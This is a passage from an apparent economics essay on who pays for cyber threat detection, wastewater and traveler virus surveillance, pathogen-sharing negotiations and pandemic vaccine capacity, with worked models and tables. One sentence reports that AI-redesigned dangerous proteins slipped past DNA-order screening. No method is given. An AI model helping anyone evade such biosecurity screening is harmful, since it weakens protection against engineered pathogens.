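- *s* is the breadth of the signals that the defender can use, such as records of logins and network traffic.

Most organizations have many attack surfaces, including email, laptops and cloud accounts. Three more symbols describe these:

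- *N* is the number of attack surfaces.
- ρ is how thinly the defender's capacity to process signals spreads across them. At 0 it isn't diluted at all, and at 1 each surface gets an equal share of a fixed capacity.
- γ is how far a signal from one surface helps with detection on another, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).

Each surface then has its own signal of *s*/*N*^ρ, plus a fraction γ of the signal from each of the other *N* − 1 surfaces. Putting this total in place of *s* gives

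R = αN^ρ / [δs(1 + γ(N − 1))]

Let ρ be 1 and α/(δs) be 0.5, so that the defender would have the advantage on a single surface. The table gives *R* for larger numbers of surfaces.

| Correlation of signals (γ) | 1 surface | 10 surfaces | 100 surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.63 | 4.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With ten surfaces, the defender needs a correlation above 0.44 to have the advantage. With a hundred surfaces, even a correlation of 0.1 removes more than nine-tenths of the attacker's advantage.

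The effect depends heavily on ρ. If processing capacity grows with the number of surfaces, ρ is 0 and *R* is 0.5 without correlation, however many surfaces there are. Bono thinks ρ is close to 1 when human analysts are the bottleneck and nearer to 0 for automated systems. AI that processes signals cheaply could therefore make correlation less necessary, though still useful. The ratio also rises as the defender invests, because the attacker gains more from learning to evade a larger defense. Bono takes γ as given and leaves out the cost of raising it.

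His formal result concerns a single organization. He argues by analogy that organizations also need one another's signals to recognize large campaigns, and that they will share too little because each receives only part of the benefit. He adds that they will spend too much on private defenses that send attackers elsewhere. Both claims are plausible, but he has not derived them from a model with several defenders.

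The analogy leaves out much of the difficulty, because a company that combines its own email and laptop records doesn't risk helping a competitor or losing customers to one. Bono also calls correlation between organizations a public good, but a group can restrict its shared detection system to participants, so the system is a club good by the two tests. Firms may still contribute too little, but the club can expel those that do.

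### Can security platforms do the pooling?

A security company that protects thousands of customers can combine their signals without asking them to share anything with one another. Customers agree to send it data as part of the service, and competitors never see that data. When the company recognizes an attack on one customer, it can update the protection of all the others. A CrowdStrike executive quoted by Bouwman and colleagues argued that an attacker detected on a single machine has to scrap all his infrastructure.

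A platform that pools threat intelligence from its customers solves much of the free-rider problem among them, because each customer contributes to the pool by buying protection for its own network. Competitors can't simply copy this pool, unlike an open-source library that a cloud company pays to repair.

The weakness of a commercial platform is that it pools signals only among its own customers. Suppose each firm has a 5 percent chance of noticing a new campaign early enough to warn others. If fifty firms pool their signals, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of them will. If two rival platforms protect 25 firms each and exchange nothing, the chance falls to 72 percent for each group. The small overlap between commercial feeds suggests that the loss from not sharing could be substantial.

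One very large platform would avoid the loss but create other problems. The platform with the most customers can offer the best detection, which attracts more customers and may eventually let it raise prices. A mistake would also affect more customers at once. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Galloway and colleagues have a similar concern about their four hubs, because so much of the shared information passes through those hubs.

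Rival vendors can share some of their threat intelligence and still compete on the rest, as members of the Cyber Threat Alliance do. They have less reason to help organizations that don't buy from any of them. A small water utility without a subscription can read the reports vendors publish, but it still needs somebody to work out what to look for on its network.

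## Who pays to detect an outbreak early?

A warning about a new virus, like one about a new group of hackers, costs almost nothing to copy but is expensive to produce, because somebody has to keep watching during long periods when there is nothing to find. Governments pay for most biosurveillance, the continuous monitoring for signs of natural or deliberate disease outbreaks. The people and companies it protects rarely buy it for themselves.

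### From a sample to a warning

Detecting an outbreak starts with collecting samples from feverish patients at clinics, sewage at treatment plants, or airport passengers who volunteer to be swabbed. Clinics miss people who never see a doctor. Sewage covers nearly everyone on the sewer network, including people without symptoms, but it doesn't show who is infected. Most people who catch polio never fall ill, so when the virus reappeared in New York State in 2022, researchers needed sewage tests to learn how far it had spread, according to The Sick Times' *Wastewater testing is vital for public health* (2026).

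A laboratory then looks for a pathogen's genetic material. The cheaper method, PCR, copies a chosen stretch of it until there is enough to detect, so it finds only what the laboratory has decided to look for. Metagenomic sequencing reads genetic fragments from everything in the sample and can detect an unexpected virus. It costs more because almost all the fragments come from bacteria and other material of no interest.

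Analysts next identify what the fragments come from and check whether the amount is growing. If something looks wrong, they need confirmation, perhaps from a second laboratory or from doctors who find infected patients. A health agency would normally wait for that confirmation before warning hospitals, other governments and the public.

### What AI adds

AI mainly helps with the analysis. Conventional software looks up each fragment in a database of known organisms, so it struggles with a virus that resembles nothing in the database. A machine-learning model can learn what viral code tends to look like. Researchers trained METAGENE-1, a seven-billion-parameter model released in January 2025, on more than 1.5 trillion letters of genetic code, mostly from wastewater. In a test on labeled data, it was better than earlier models at separating fragments of human pathogens from other fragments,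 but noticing a new epidemic among billions of fragments is harder.

Analysts can also search for signs of genetic engineering. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project of the nonprofit SecureBio, sequences sewage from American cities and looks for fragments that join part of a known virus's genetic sequence to a sequence from another source. Conventional software can do much of this, but AI may matter more against someone who uses AI to design a pathogen. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins had gone undetected by the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders. Surveillance that relies on similarity to known threats could have the same weakness.

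Other systems look for unusual patterns in health records, news and travel. The forecasting center at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, uses emergency department data to estimate where COVID-19 is growing. In late September 2026, it estimated that COVID-19 was growing in 14 states (Ladyzhets, 2026, *National COVID-19 trends, September 29*). BlueDot, a Canadian company that scans news and other sources with AI, became well known for alerting its clients to the outbreak in Wuhan on December 31, 2019. ProMED, a free service whose expert moderators read local reports, had posted a notice the day before.

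The more metagenomic sequencing a laboratory does, the earlier it can detect an outbreak. Suppose one in ten million genetic fragments in a city's sewage comes from a new virus when 1 percent of residents catch it in a week, and analysts need 100 of those fragments to be confident. The laboratory would then have to read a billion fragments a week. If each billion costs $2,000 to read, one site would cost about $104,000 a year. The table shows the cost of finding the virus sooner if infections double every five days.

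| Share of the city infected that week | Sequencing cost per site, per year | Days gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $104,000 | 0 |
| 0.5% | $208,000 | 5 |
| 0.25% | $416,000 | 10 |
| 0.125% | $832,000 | 15 |

Detecting the virus another five days earlier doubles the total cost of sequencing. An AI model that could recognize the virus from 25 fragments instead of 100 would raise the alarm ten days earlier without any more sequencing. These prices and shares are illustrative, and the real shares vary greatly between viruses.

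A more sensitive system also tends to raise more false alarms. If 1,300 sites each test once a week, and one test in a thousand gives a false alarm, staff would have to investigate about 68 false alarms a year. Their time is rival, like that of the maintainers who read bug reports. Funding doesn't guarantee that an agency will have the staff. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System*, Congress kept CDC's funding roughly flat in fiscal 2026, but by May the agency had lost about 28 percent of its workforce since late 2024.

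### Recent successes and failures

Measles outbreaks have provided some of the best recent tests of sewage monitoring. In August 2025, sewage in Mesa County, Colorado, tested positive about a week before doctors confirmed two cases. Neither patient knew of any exposure to measles. Officials traced 225 of their contacts and found five more cases. In Oregon, researchers later tested stored sewage samples from an outbreak of 30 cases and found the virus in samples taken about ten weeks before the first reports, according to The Independent's *CDC studies show value of nationwide wastewater disease surveillance*. Nobody had tested those samples at the time, so officials missed a warning they could have had.

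Sewage testing did less well in Wisconsin. *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance* (Shafer, 2026) describes two unrelated measles cases there in February 2026, only one of which the testing detected. The other patient had a type of measles virus called B3, which caused about 5 to 10 percent of American cases in 2025. Public health officials later released a modified laboratory procedure that detects B3 better, according to EIN Presswire's *CDC report notes challenges of using wastewater detection for measles, other viruses*. If a routine test can miss a known type of a familiar virus, a negative result is weak evidence that an unfamiliar virus is absent.

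Sewage testing has also detected new variants early. Marc Johnson, a virologist at the University of Missouri, told The Sick Times that when American laboratories found their first patient with the COVID-19 variant BA.3.2, sewage researchers had already found it in about 20 states.

These results support sewage testing more than they support AI. They came from tests for known viruses, and it is hard to find a public case in which an AI model caught a dangerous new pathogen that other methods would have missed.

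### Which parts can a provider charge for?

| Part | Type of good | Who has a reason to pay |
|---|---|---|
| A patient's test | Private good with some benefit to others | The patient, hospital or insurer |
| Sampling and sequencing a town's sewage | Rival work that produces a non-rival result | A health department or a donor |
| Genetic sequences | Club good in a restricted database, public good in an open one | Governments and researchers |
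| A paid dashboard or alert service | Club good | Organizations that can act on the information |
| A public warning | Public good | Governments |

A company can sell a warning to its clients before anyone else learns of it. But if the clients respond by canceling trips or buying up masks, other people may guess the reason. The company also has little left to sell once a health agency issues the same warning to everyone.

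People use free warnings for private purposes. Those with Long COVID, for example, may schedule medical appointments for weeks when the local virus level is low. A few might pay for this information, but the amount would reflect only their own risk.

How an agency describes its findings also matters. In late September 2026, CDC rated the national level of COVID-19 in sewage "low", while WastewaterSCAN, a separate program led by university researchers, rated it "high". CDC's rating compares the current level only with the previous two years. Truthout's *CDC Maps Are Downplaying the Current Surge in COVID-19 Infections*, which is critical of the agency, reports that CDC raised its threshold for "high" by more than 75 percent between 2024 and 2026 without announcing the changes in advance. CDC has given technical reasons for the revisions. By the article's calculation, at least 37 states would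 have been in a higher category in November under the 2024 thresholds. Outsiders could make this comparison because the underlying measurements are public.

### What two weeks are worth

Suppose infections double every five days, and health officials normally start to respond once 7,000 people have caught a virus. A warning 14 days earlier comes 2.8 doublings sooner. Since 2^2.8 is about 7, officials can start to respond when about 1,000 people have caught it.

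Some of that gain disappears if officials take longer to act on an early warning, perhaps because they need more evidence. With a doubling time of *T* days, a lead of *L* days and an extra delay of *D* days, the number of infections at the start of the response falls by a factor of

2^((L − D)/T)

| Doubling time | 14 days earlier, no extra delay | 14 days earlier, 7 days lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 25 times fewer | 5 times fewer |
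| 5 days | 7 times fewer | 2.6 times fewer |
| 10 days | 2.6 times fewer | 1.6 times fewer |

How much an early warning helps depends on how officials respond. If they can make infections fall, responding when there are a seventh as many should mean roughly a seventh as many later. If they can only slow the spread, responding two weeks sooner may delay the peak by about two weeks without making it much smaller. If they do nothing, the warning has no effect on the epidemic.

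Most of the value of a warning comes from what other people do with it. A hospital that isolates a patient protects people who have never seen a sewage report. Those people can't tell whether they would otherwise have been infected, so a provider would not know whom to bill even if it had a legal right to charge.

*The Case for Sustaining Wastewater Surveillance Capabilities in the U.S* (Nascimento de Lima, Williams and colleagues, 2025), from the policy research organization RAND, estimates the net benefit of a system like the American one at nearly $1,500 per person in the first year of a pandemic similar to COVID-19, or around $500 billion for about 340 million Americans. If such a pandemic has a one in fifty chance of starting in any year, the system is worth about $30 per person per year and costs about 37 cents. The estimate depends on assumptions about how well governments respond,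 but even if it were twenty times too high, the system would still be worth about four times its cost.

### A national system on temporary money

The National Wastewater Surveillance System, which CDC launched in September 2020, had about 1,300 sites covering 144 million Americans by June 2026. The federal government put more than $500 million into it between 2021 and 2024, mostly through grants to state and local health departments. Most of this money came from a 2021 COVID-19 relief law, so the funding was temporary.

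Water Online's *National Wastewater Surveillance System Funding Appears Secure For 2026* (2026) reported in February that a new spending law seemed to have prevented a funding crisis. But the system still had no regular budget line. The Senate Appropriations Committee's tables for CDC's 2026 funding list $43 million for advanced molecular detection (the sequencing of pathogens) and $30 million for outbreak forecasting and a related data platform, but nothing specifically for wastewater. A lobbyist for the American Society for Microbiology called the system's funding over the previous year a "patchwork".

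Proposals for future funding differ widely. The Trump administration wanted to cut spending from about $125 million a year to about $25 million. According to Maxwell School's *Larsen Speaks to Newsweek About Funding Cuts* (2026), this could end national tracking of anything beyond seasonal diseases such as flu and COVID-19. The system would then lose much of its value as an early warning, since the next pandemic may not be a seasonal disease. The microbiologists and nearly 20 other organizations asked for at least $120 million for fiscal 2027, and a bill in the House would provide $150 million a year through 2030. In *The President's 2027 Budget wants to destroy the CDC again*, Faust (2026) expected Congress to reject the administration's wider plan for CDC, as it had the year before.

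States have shown little sign of taking over the funding of wastewater monitoring. Most states that answered The Sick Times' questions said all their money for it came from the CDC. Ohio had enough to last until July 2029, but Massachusetts and Utah had enough only until July 2027. California had 80 sites reporting to the CDC, while Louisiana and Mississippi each had fewer than five.

This reluctance is odd if RAND's figure is right. California has about 39 million people, so at $30 each it would gain more than $1 billion a year from early warning, many times the cost of the whole national system. It should be willing to pay for everybody, like the cloud company that gained 120 from a repair costing 100. State officials may not believe such estimates, or may be unable to budget for a danger that could be decades away. Another possible explanation is that several states are in the same position,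 and each would rather the federal government paid.

CDC also tests travelers through its Traveler-based Genomic Surveillance program, which began in 2021 with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and an airport testing company. The program swabs volunteers at major airports and tests wastewater from aircraft. In its first few months it found the COVID-19 variant BA.2 seven days before any other American report, and BA.3 forty-three days before. It also helped researchers trace BA.3.2. The 2026 tables have no separate line for this program either. The nearest is $57.8 million for quarantine, which covers much other work at ports and borders.

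A few airports can sample people from many countries, so traveler testing is a cheap way to monitor places that publish little disease data. But it can find a virus only after an infected person boards a plane, and it doesn't help detect outbreaks that start in the country doing the testing.

Britain has also struggled to keep sewage testing going. England's COVID-19 wastewater program covered most of the population, but the government ended it in March 2022. In 2024 it announced plans to expand rapid metagenomic testing of patients with severe respiratory infections from one London hospital to as many as 30 sites. Doctors can use the results to choose a treatment, so each test has a private benefit that a sewage sample lacks. This may make hospital testing easier to sustain, though it can only find a virus once someone is ill enough to need a hospital.

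The European Union has put wastewater monitoring into permanent law. Its revised directive on urban wastewater, in force since January 2025, requires governments to set up national arrangements for deciding which health threats to look for in sewage. Each country still has to find the money and can choose to do very little, but the legal duty remains when emergency budgets run out.

### When the government stops buying

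Commercial companies do much of the practical work in the United States. Verily, a health technology company, has tested sewage for CDC since 2023, mostly in places where state programs are weaker. Its contract was due to end in August 2026, and CDC planned to extend it to mid-September. By the end of that month CDC warned of a "brief gap" in data from about 200 sites while it awarded a new contract. Apparently no other customer was ready to pay to keep those results public during the gap.

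Something similar happened in San Diego, an early leader in sewage testing with a large biotechnology industry. A program run by two research institutions and a children's hospital stopped collecting samples in April 2025, when the federal money it received through the county ended (de Marco, 2025, *Federal funding cuts force San Diego’s COVID-19 wastewater surveillance program to pause*).

Ginkgo's biosecurity business had revenue of about $334 million in 2022, much of it from testing schoolchildren for COVID-19 with public money. Revenue fell to about $108 million in 2023 and $53 million in 2024. Much of the remaining demand came from governments, including CDC's traveler program. School testing is closer to a private good than monitoring for unknown threats is, so these figures don't show how much private money early warning has attracted.

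Charging the users of a free service can also drive away the people who produce it. In 2023 ProMED ran short of money, although readers had relied on it for decades and its running costs were tiny compared with what an early warning could save. It planned to sell subscriptions and restrict access to its archive. Many of its moderators, who received little pay, stopped work in protest.

Some private buyers will pay for narrower products, such as a dashboard of local virus levels. A hospital can use it to plan staffing, and a drug company can use it to predict sales or follow new variants. But both are mainly interested in diseases that are already common, so their subscriptions are unlikely to fund much searching for unknown ones.

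### Would insurers, airlines or drug companies pay?

Some companies may lose enough in a pandemic to justify buying early warning, and insurers seem the best candidates. Suppose early warning of a pandemic would save a health insurer with 50 million customers $150 per customer in claims, a tenth of RAND's estimated benefit. If a pandemic has a one in fifty chance of starting each year, early warning is worth $150 million a year to that insurer, more than the American wastewater system costs. An insurer with 10 million customers would gain $30 million a year, so five of that size could pay for such a system together.

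But a tenth may be far too much. In the spring of 2020, profits at large American health insurers rose because people put off other medical care. Life insurers have a clearer interest, since they pay when customers die, but many people at greatest risk from COVID-19 were old and had little or no life insurance. An insurer that paid for the system would also cut its competitors' claims.

Airlines lose a lot in a pandemic, but an early warning can hurt them too, because governments may respond by closing borders. If the outbreak then dies out, they have lost passengers for nothing. Airlines may also expect a bailout. The US government gave them $54 billion to help pay their workers during the COVID-19 pandemic.

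A drug company gains from learning about a new virus before its rivals do, so it would pay most for secret information, which is worth much less to everybody else. If the information is public, the company can use it without paying for the monitoring.

The objection does show that there is some private demand. Companies might contribute to a system that governments already run, particularly if they received better local data in return. They seem unlikely to start one for unknown pathogens, because they would have to pay every year for a warning that may never come and that competitors would share if it did.

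### Reporting bad news about yourself

Countries face a harder version of the same problem. Each gains when others report outbreaks quickly, but a country that reports its own may lose trade and tourism. In November 2021, scientists in South Africa and Botswana identified the Omicron variant and reported it within days. Many governments responded by banning travelers from southern Africa, although the variant had already spread elsewhere.

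Suppose a health ministry finds a suspicious group of cases that has a 10 percent chance of becoming an epidemic. Reporting it will cost the country $1 billion in lost trade and travel. If the epidemic is real, an early report will save the country $5 billion and the rest of the world $500 billion. The country's expected gain from reporting is only $0.5 billion, less than the $1 billion cost, so it does better to wait for more evidence. Waiting costs the rest of the world an expected $50 billion. A reliable promise of slightly more than $0.5 billion in compensation would change the decision.

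Compensation that is too generous would encourage false alarms, and compensation that depends on a confirmed epidemic would come too late to reward the early report. Governments may find it easier to agree not to impose needless travel bans. International health rules already discourage such bans but have no effective penalty for governments that ignore them.

A country that tests travelers relies less on other governments' honesty, because it can find a foreign outbreak in the wastewater of arriving planes. Testing may also discourage governments from hiding outbreaks, since a government gains little by hiding one that others will soon discover.

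Other countries may be unable to monitor for outbreaks. If a well-monitored country would find a virus after 100 infections and an unmonitored one only after 10,000, the unmonitored country would find it 33 days later, assuming infections double every five days. Doubling the sensitivity of the better system would gain only five days, and only if the outbreak began there. Warning is therefore partly a weakest-link good, and a rich country may get more protection from paying for a laboratory abroad than from improving its own. The US budget for 2026 includes $293.2 million for CDC's work on protecting public health in other countries, more than twice what the domestic wastewater system costs.

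### Who may use the sequence of a new virus?

Researchers everywhere need a new virus's genetic sequence to design tests and to train AI models to detect it. The CDC report on the missed measles case in Wisconsin called for publicly available whole-genome sequences. But the country that finds a virus may have reason to keep the samples and the sequence to itself.

Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu with the World Health Organization (WHO) around the start of 2007, because foreign companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Under a compromise reached in 2011, manufacturers that use WHO's flu laboratory network now contribute a total of $28 million a year and sign contracts promising WHO some of their products in a pandemic. In effect, they pay a toll to use the network, although its warnings remain free.

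Governments are trying to agree on something similar for other pathogens. They adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing for later. Under the annex, countries would rapidly share pathogens and their sequences in return for access to the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. According to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, countries cannot begin to sign and ratify the agreement until the annex is finished.

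The main dispute is about when access becomes conditional. Developed countries want people to be able to use pathogen sequences anonymously. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* sets out the objection that developing countries would then give away their data with no guarantee of receiving the vaccines or treatments that come from it. A country loses its bargaining power once it publishes a sequence, because WHO might not know which companies then use it.

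Negotiators had two proposals to consider by July 2026. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that both the Africa Group and the European Union want a laboratory network coordinated by WHO and legally binding contracts. They disagree on where materials and data should be held, on what terms people may share them, and when a user starts to owe something in return. Negotiators have also disagreed on whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms for WHO to build on. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the September round raised the need for contracts.

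Under the Africa Group's model, states or regions would keep control of the materials and data. A manufacturer would need one agreement with the country or a regional hub for access and another with WHO on sharing the benefits, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*. This would give developing countries bargaining power, but it could also slow detection if a laboratory comparing a new virus with thousands of others had to seek permission from several hubs.

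It might help to let anyone use a sequence to recognize or track an outbreak, and require companies to share benefits only when they develop a product from it. The warning could then stay a public good. However, it is hard to prove which sequences a company used, particularly if it trained an AI model on millions of them. A contract that applies to every company selling pandemic products, whatever data it used, would avoid this problem, but companies have less reason to sign if they can get the sequences anyway.

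The talks have continued without an agreement. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments ended a round on November 13 and reaffirmed their aim to finish the annex in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* reports that three more sessions are due between January and March. The United States left WHO in January 2026, so it may end up outside the agreement and still benefit from any warnings other countries publish.

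## Are countermeasures prepared in advance private or public goods?

Countermeasures are the vaccines, drugs, tests and protective equipment that people use against a biological threat. A warning about a new virus does little good without them. Most are private goods by the time they reach a user, but it is much harder to find someone who will pay to have them ready before anyone knows which disease is coming.

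### The parts of a countermeasure

| Part | Type of good | Who has a reason to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Design of a vaccine or drug | Club good under a patent or secrecy, public good once published | A company that expects sales, a donor or a government |
| Trial data | Non-rival, and only partly excludable | A company that expects sales, or a government |
| Dose | Private good, often with a benefit to others | Patients, insurers, governments |
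| Stockpile | Rival doses that a whole country can share | Governments |
| Standing factory capacity | Private good | Governments, and companies that can use it in normal times |
| Mask | Private good with a benefit to others | Wearers, employers, hospitals |
| Clean air in a building | Club good for the people inside | The building's owner or tenant |

Companies trade designs much like other private property. AbTherx (2026), which breeds mice with human-like antibody genes, agreed to work with Red Queen Bio, a start-up that uses AI to design antibodies (proteins that stick to a virus and can disable it). Red Queen Bio may sell any drugs that result, and AbTherx gets research payments, plus royalties that nobody would pay if rivals were free to copy the designs.

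Knowledge is harder to own the more general it is. The chapter *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, by Glennerster, Che and colleagues, calls research that helps against many diseases a global public good.

Trial data fall between private and public goods. A company can keep the details confidential, and American law bars regulators for twelve years from approving a copy of a new biological drug that relies on the original's trial results. But the main result soon becomes public. If a vaccine aimed at one part of a virus works, competitors learn that this part is a good target.

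A stockpiled dose of anthrax vaccine is an unusually pure private good. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so the dose protects only the person who receives it. Households still don't buy it, since each is very unlikely to need it. Emergent BioSolutions (2026) announced in September that BARDA, the US agency that pays for medical countermeasures, would buy about $24 million of its newer anthrax vaccine. The Department of War had ordered up to $21.5 million of an older one. A government can keep one stock and send it wherever an attack happens, so it needs far fewer doses than it has citizens. A well-known stockpile may also discourage an attack, which would benefit every resident.

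### Buyers who pay only for their own protection

A vaccine against a contagious disease also protects people who don't take it, and its maker can't charge them. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, each infected person would infect two others if nobody were immune. Catching the disease costs a person $1,000. A vaccine blocks infection completely, and people decide whether to buy it before the outbreak starts. If a share *c* of the town has the vaccine, an unvaccinated person's chance *z* of catching the disease is the solution of a standard equation for the size of an epidemic:

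z = 1 − e^(−2(1 − c)z)

The most that another buyer would pay is *z* × $1,000.

| Share vaccinated | Most that another buyer would pay | Infections in the town | Maker's revenue at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $797 | 797 | $0 |
| 20% | $642 | 514 | $128,000 |
| 30% | $511 | 358 | $153,000 |
| 40% | $314 | 188 | $126,000 |
| 50% | $0 | 0 | $0 |

The first 200 doses prevent about 1.4 infections each. The last 100, which take coverage from 40 to 50 percent, prevent about 1.9 each. So the doses become more valuable to the town as buyers lose interest in them. At a price of $200, people stop buying once about 44 percent of the town is vaccinated. Another 58 doses would cost $11,600 and prevent 112 infections, a benefit worth $112,000.

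A company without competitors would stop even earlier, at about 31 percent coverage, where its revenue is highest. Roughly a third of the town would then catch the disease. The economists Pierre-Yves Geoffard and Tomas Philipson made the general argument in 1997 that a market is unlikely to eradicate a disease, because demand for a vaccine falls as the disease becomes rarer. A company that did eradicate the disease would also lose its customers.

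This effect is weaker for vaccines that don't reliably stop transmission. The COVID-19 vaccines gave less lasting protection against infection than health officials had hoped. Even so, they prevented more than 14 million deaths in their first year, according to research cited by Glennerster and colleagues. Much of that benefit went to the people who were vaccinated. Others gained because businesses and schools could reopen, and vaccine makers couldn't charge them for that either.

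Michael Kremer and Christopher Snyder (2015) found another reason why vaccines earn too little, which applies even if a vaccine protects only its buyer. Suppose a disease would cost anyone who catches it $10,000. Out of 1,000 people, 900 have a 2 percent chance of catching it and 100 have a 20 percent chance. Those at low risk would pay up to $200 for a vaccine and those at high risk up to $2,000. The maker can't tell them apart, so it has to charge everyone the same price. It earns $200,000 whether it sells to everybody at $200 or only to the high-risk group at $2,000. A company that sells a cure can charge $10,000 to each person who falls ill, on average 38 people, and earn $380,000.

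The cure earns nearly twice as much as the vaccine, although the vaccine could have kept all 38 people from falling ill. The vaccine's seller has the same difficulty as the company that repaired a library for forty firms, whereas the cure's seller can tell who needs it because they are already ill. We should therefore expect private money to favor treatments over prevention, which is a disadvantage when a disease spreads before people notice symptoms.

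### What sellers expect to earn in an emergency

A company that prepares for a pandemic has good reason to expect that governments won't let it charge a very high price when one arrives.

Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, estimated what vaccine factories and their supply chains were worth during the pandemic. They assumed that the pandemic was doing $1 trillion of harm a month, counting health and education as well as lost output. Enough capacity to make 3 billion courses of vaccine a year (a course is the full set of doses for one person) would then be worth $17.4 trillion, or over $5,800 per course. Governments were paying between $6 and $40 per course.

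That average overstates the value of building more, because the first courses do the most good. In the same estimates, the first billion courses of annual capacity were worth $10.5 trillion, the third billion $2.4 trillion and the fifth billion $0.9 trillion. Another billion courses on top of the 3 billion would have been worth $989 each if the capacity had opened in April 2021 and $576 each if it had opened in July. Even $576 is more than 14 times the highest price.

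Under a fixed price, a manufacturer earns the same for a dose delivered in July as for one delivered in April, so it can save money by building a smaller factory and filling its orders slowly. According to Glennerster and colleagues, penalties for late delivery would not fix this, because penalties anywhere near the social cost of delay would bankrupt most firms.

At these prices, Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine brought in about $37 billion in 2021. Such profits may not persuade companies to prepare for the next pandemic, because Pfizer could expand production after the pandemic had begun, when governments were already placing orders. In July 2020, the United States agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for the first 100 million doses if regulators cleared them. A company that waits for such an order loses some early sales but avoids the risk of building a factory that never runs.

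### A factory that may never run

Suppose a factory costs $1 billion and there is a 20 percent chance that a pandemic will call for it within ten years. It would then make 500 million doses and earn $10 on each, after the cost of producing them. That comes to $5 billion, so the expected revenue is

0.2 × 500 million × $10 = $1 billion

Without any delay in payment, the factory would only break even. If the money would arrive after five years on average, and investors want a return of 10 percent a year, it is worth about $620 million today, so the company would lose $380 million by building.

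If each dose is worth $500 to society, the expected benefit is

0.2 × 500 million × $500 = $50 billion

A value of $500 per dose is slightly above the top of Castillo and colleagues' range for additional capacity, assuming two doses per course. At half that value, the expected benefit would still be $25 billion, far more than the $400 million a government might pay the company to build the factory.

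This example doesn't involve free riding, because the company can withhold a dose until somebody pays. It doesn't build because the buyer may not appear for years, if ever, and because it expects to earn only $10 on a dose worth $500. If it expected to earn $17 per dose, it would build without help.

Only a government is likely to pay for the factory before the pandemic. A family could in principle reserve a dose in advance, as people buy fire insurance, and spread over 500 million doses, the factory would cost only $2 per dose. But a reservation is worth little if the government is likely to take over the supply in an emergency and give the first doses to nurses and the elderly. There are good medical reasons for doing that, but the prospect of it removes most of the private market for readiness.

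### Which country should pay?

*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) gives the most detailed estimate of what the whole world should spend on preparing for pandemics. It estimates how severe pandemics tend to be from records of epidemics since 1600, and how often they arrive from the last 20 years of data. In its model, a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 has about a 1 percent chance of starting each year, and the expected loss from all future pandemics is $712 billion a year.

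Their proposed program would spend $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year afterwards on factories and supplies, so that 70 percent of the world could be vaccinated within six months of a new pandemic. Vaccinating that many people would take over a year and a half at the peak rate of mRNA vaccine production during COVID-19, which was 580 million doses a month. The program's net gain, compared with waiting for the pandemic before building, is more than $500 billion.

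The estimate depends heavily on how often pandemics occur, which nobody can measure well. By a rough calculation, the program's benefits would still exceed its costs by more than $150 billion if pandemics were half as likely. The larger uncertainty may be whether anyone could keep so much equipment and so many trained workers ready for decades. Emergent BioSolutions had a US contract to keep vaccine capacity in reserve, but contamination at its plant spoiled COVID-19 vaccine in 2021. One remedy is to have reserve factories make ordinary vaccines in normal times.

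In their chapter on vaccines, Glennerster and colleagues contrast research with factory capacity, which they call a "rivalrous private good". A country that reserves part of an existing factory makes other countries wait longer, but one that pays for a new factory helps them, because it competes less for the remaining supply and can sell or give away doses after supplying its own people.

Other countries therefore have some reason to wait, but the countries that would benefit most shouldn't need their help. According to Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, the United States would gain $61 billion ($183 per person) by preparing alone, and Brazil would gain $15 billion ($70 per person). In Olson's terms, the world is a privileged group, and in the model it is never stable for every country to do nothing.

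Governments have bought some readiness, but much less than this. Germany signed contracts in 2022 with five manufacturers to keep production lines available. In 2023 the European Union agreed to pay up to €160 million a year to reserve capacity for 325 million doses a year. At that rate, two doses for 70 percent of the EU's roughly 450 million people would take almost two years to make. Politicians may find it hard to defend paying for idle factories every year, just as American states have been slow to take over the much smaller cost of testing sewage.

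Poorer countries could share capacity. Suppose ten countries each have a 5 percent chance per year of a regional outbreak that needs one factory's output. If the outbreaks are independent, two shared factories, rather than ten, would be enough in almost 99 years out of 100. The shared factories are a club good with crowding, like Buchanan's swimming pool. Sharing works worst in a pandemic, when every member needs the factories in the same year. The host country may also refuse to let doses leave. India and some EU countries restricted vaccine exports during COVID-19, and Glennerster and colleagues suggest that small countries may be more trustworthy hosts because they need fewer doses themselves.

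### What AI makes cheaper

AI has made the most progress on design. Chai Discovery, an American company, reported in June 2025 that its model Chai-2 had designed antibodies against 52 targets. The company tested at most 20 designs per target and found at least one that bound for half of the targets. Researchers without such a model might have to screen thousands or millions of candidates. These are the company's own results, and binding to a target is only the first of many things a drug has to do.

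Red Queen Bio uses a similar process, in which its AI proposes antibodies, the laboratory makes and tests them, and the results go back into the model to improve the next set. *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is starting with bird flu and other influenza viruses and plans its first clinical trials in 2027. It wants to work on coronaviruses, Ebola-like viruses and relatives of smallpox later.

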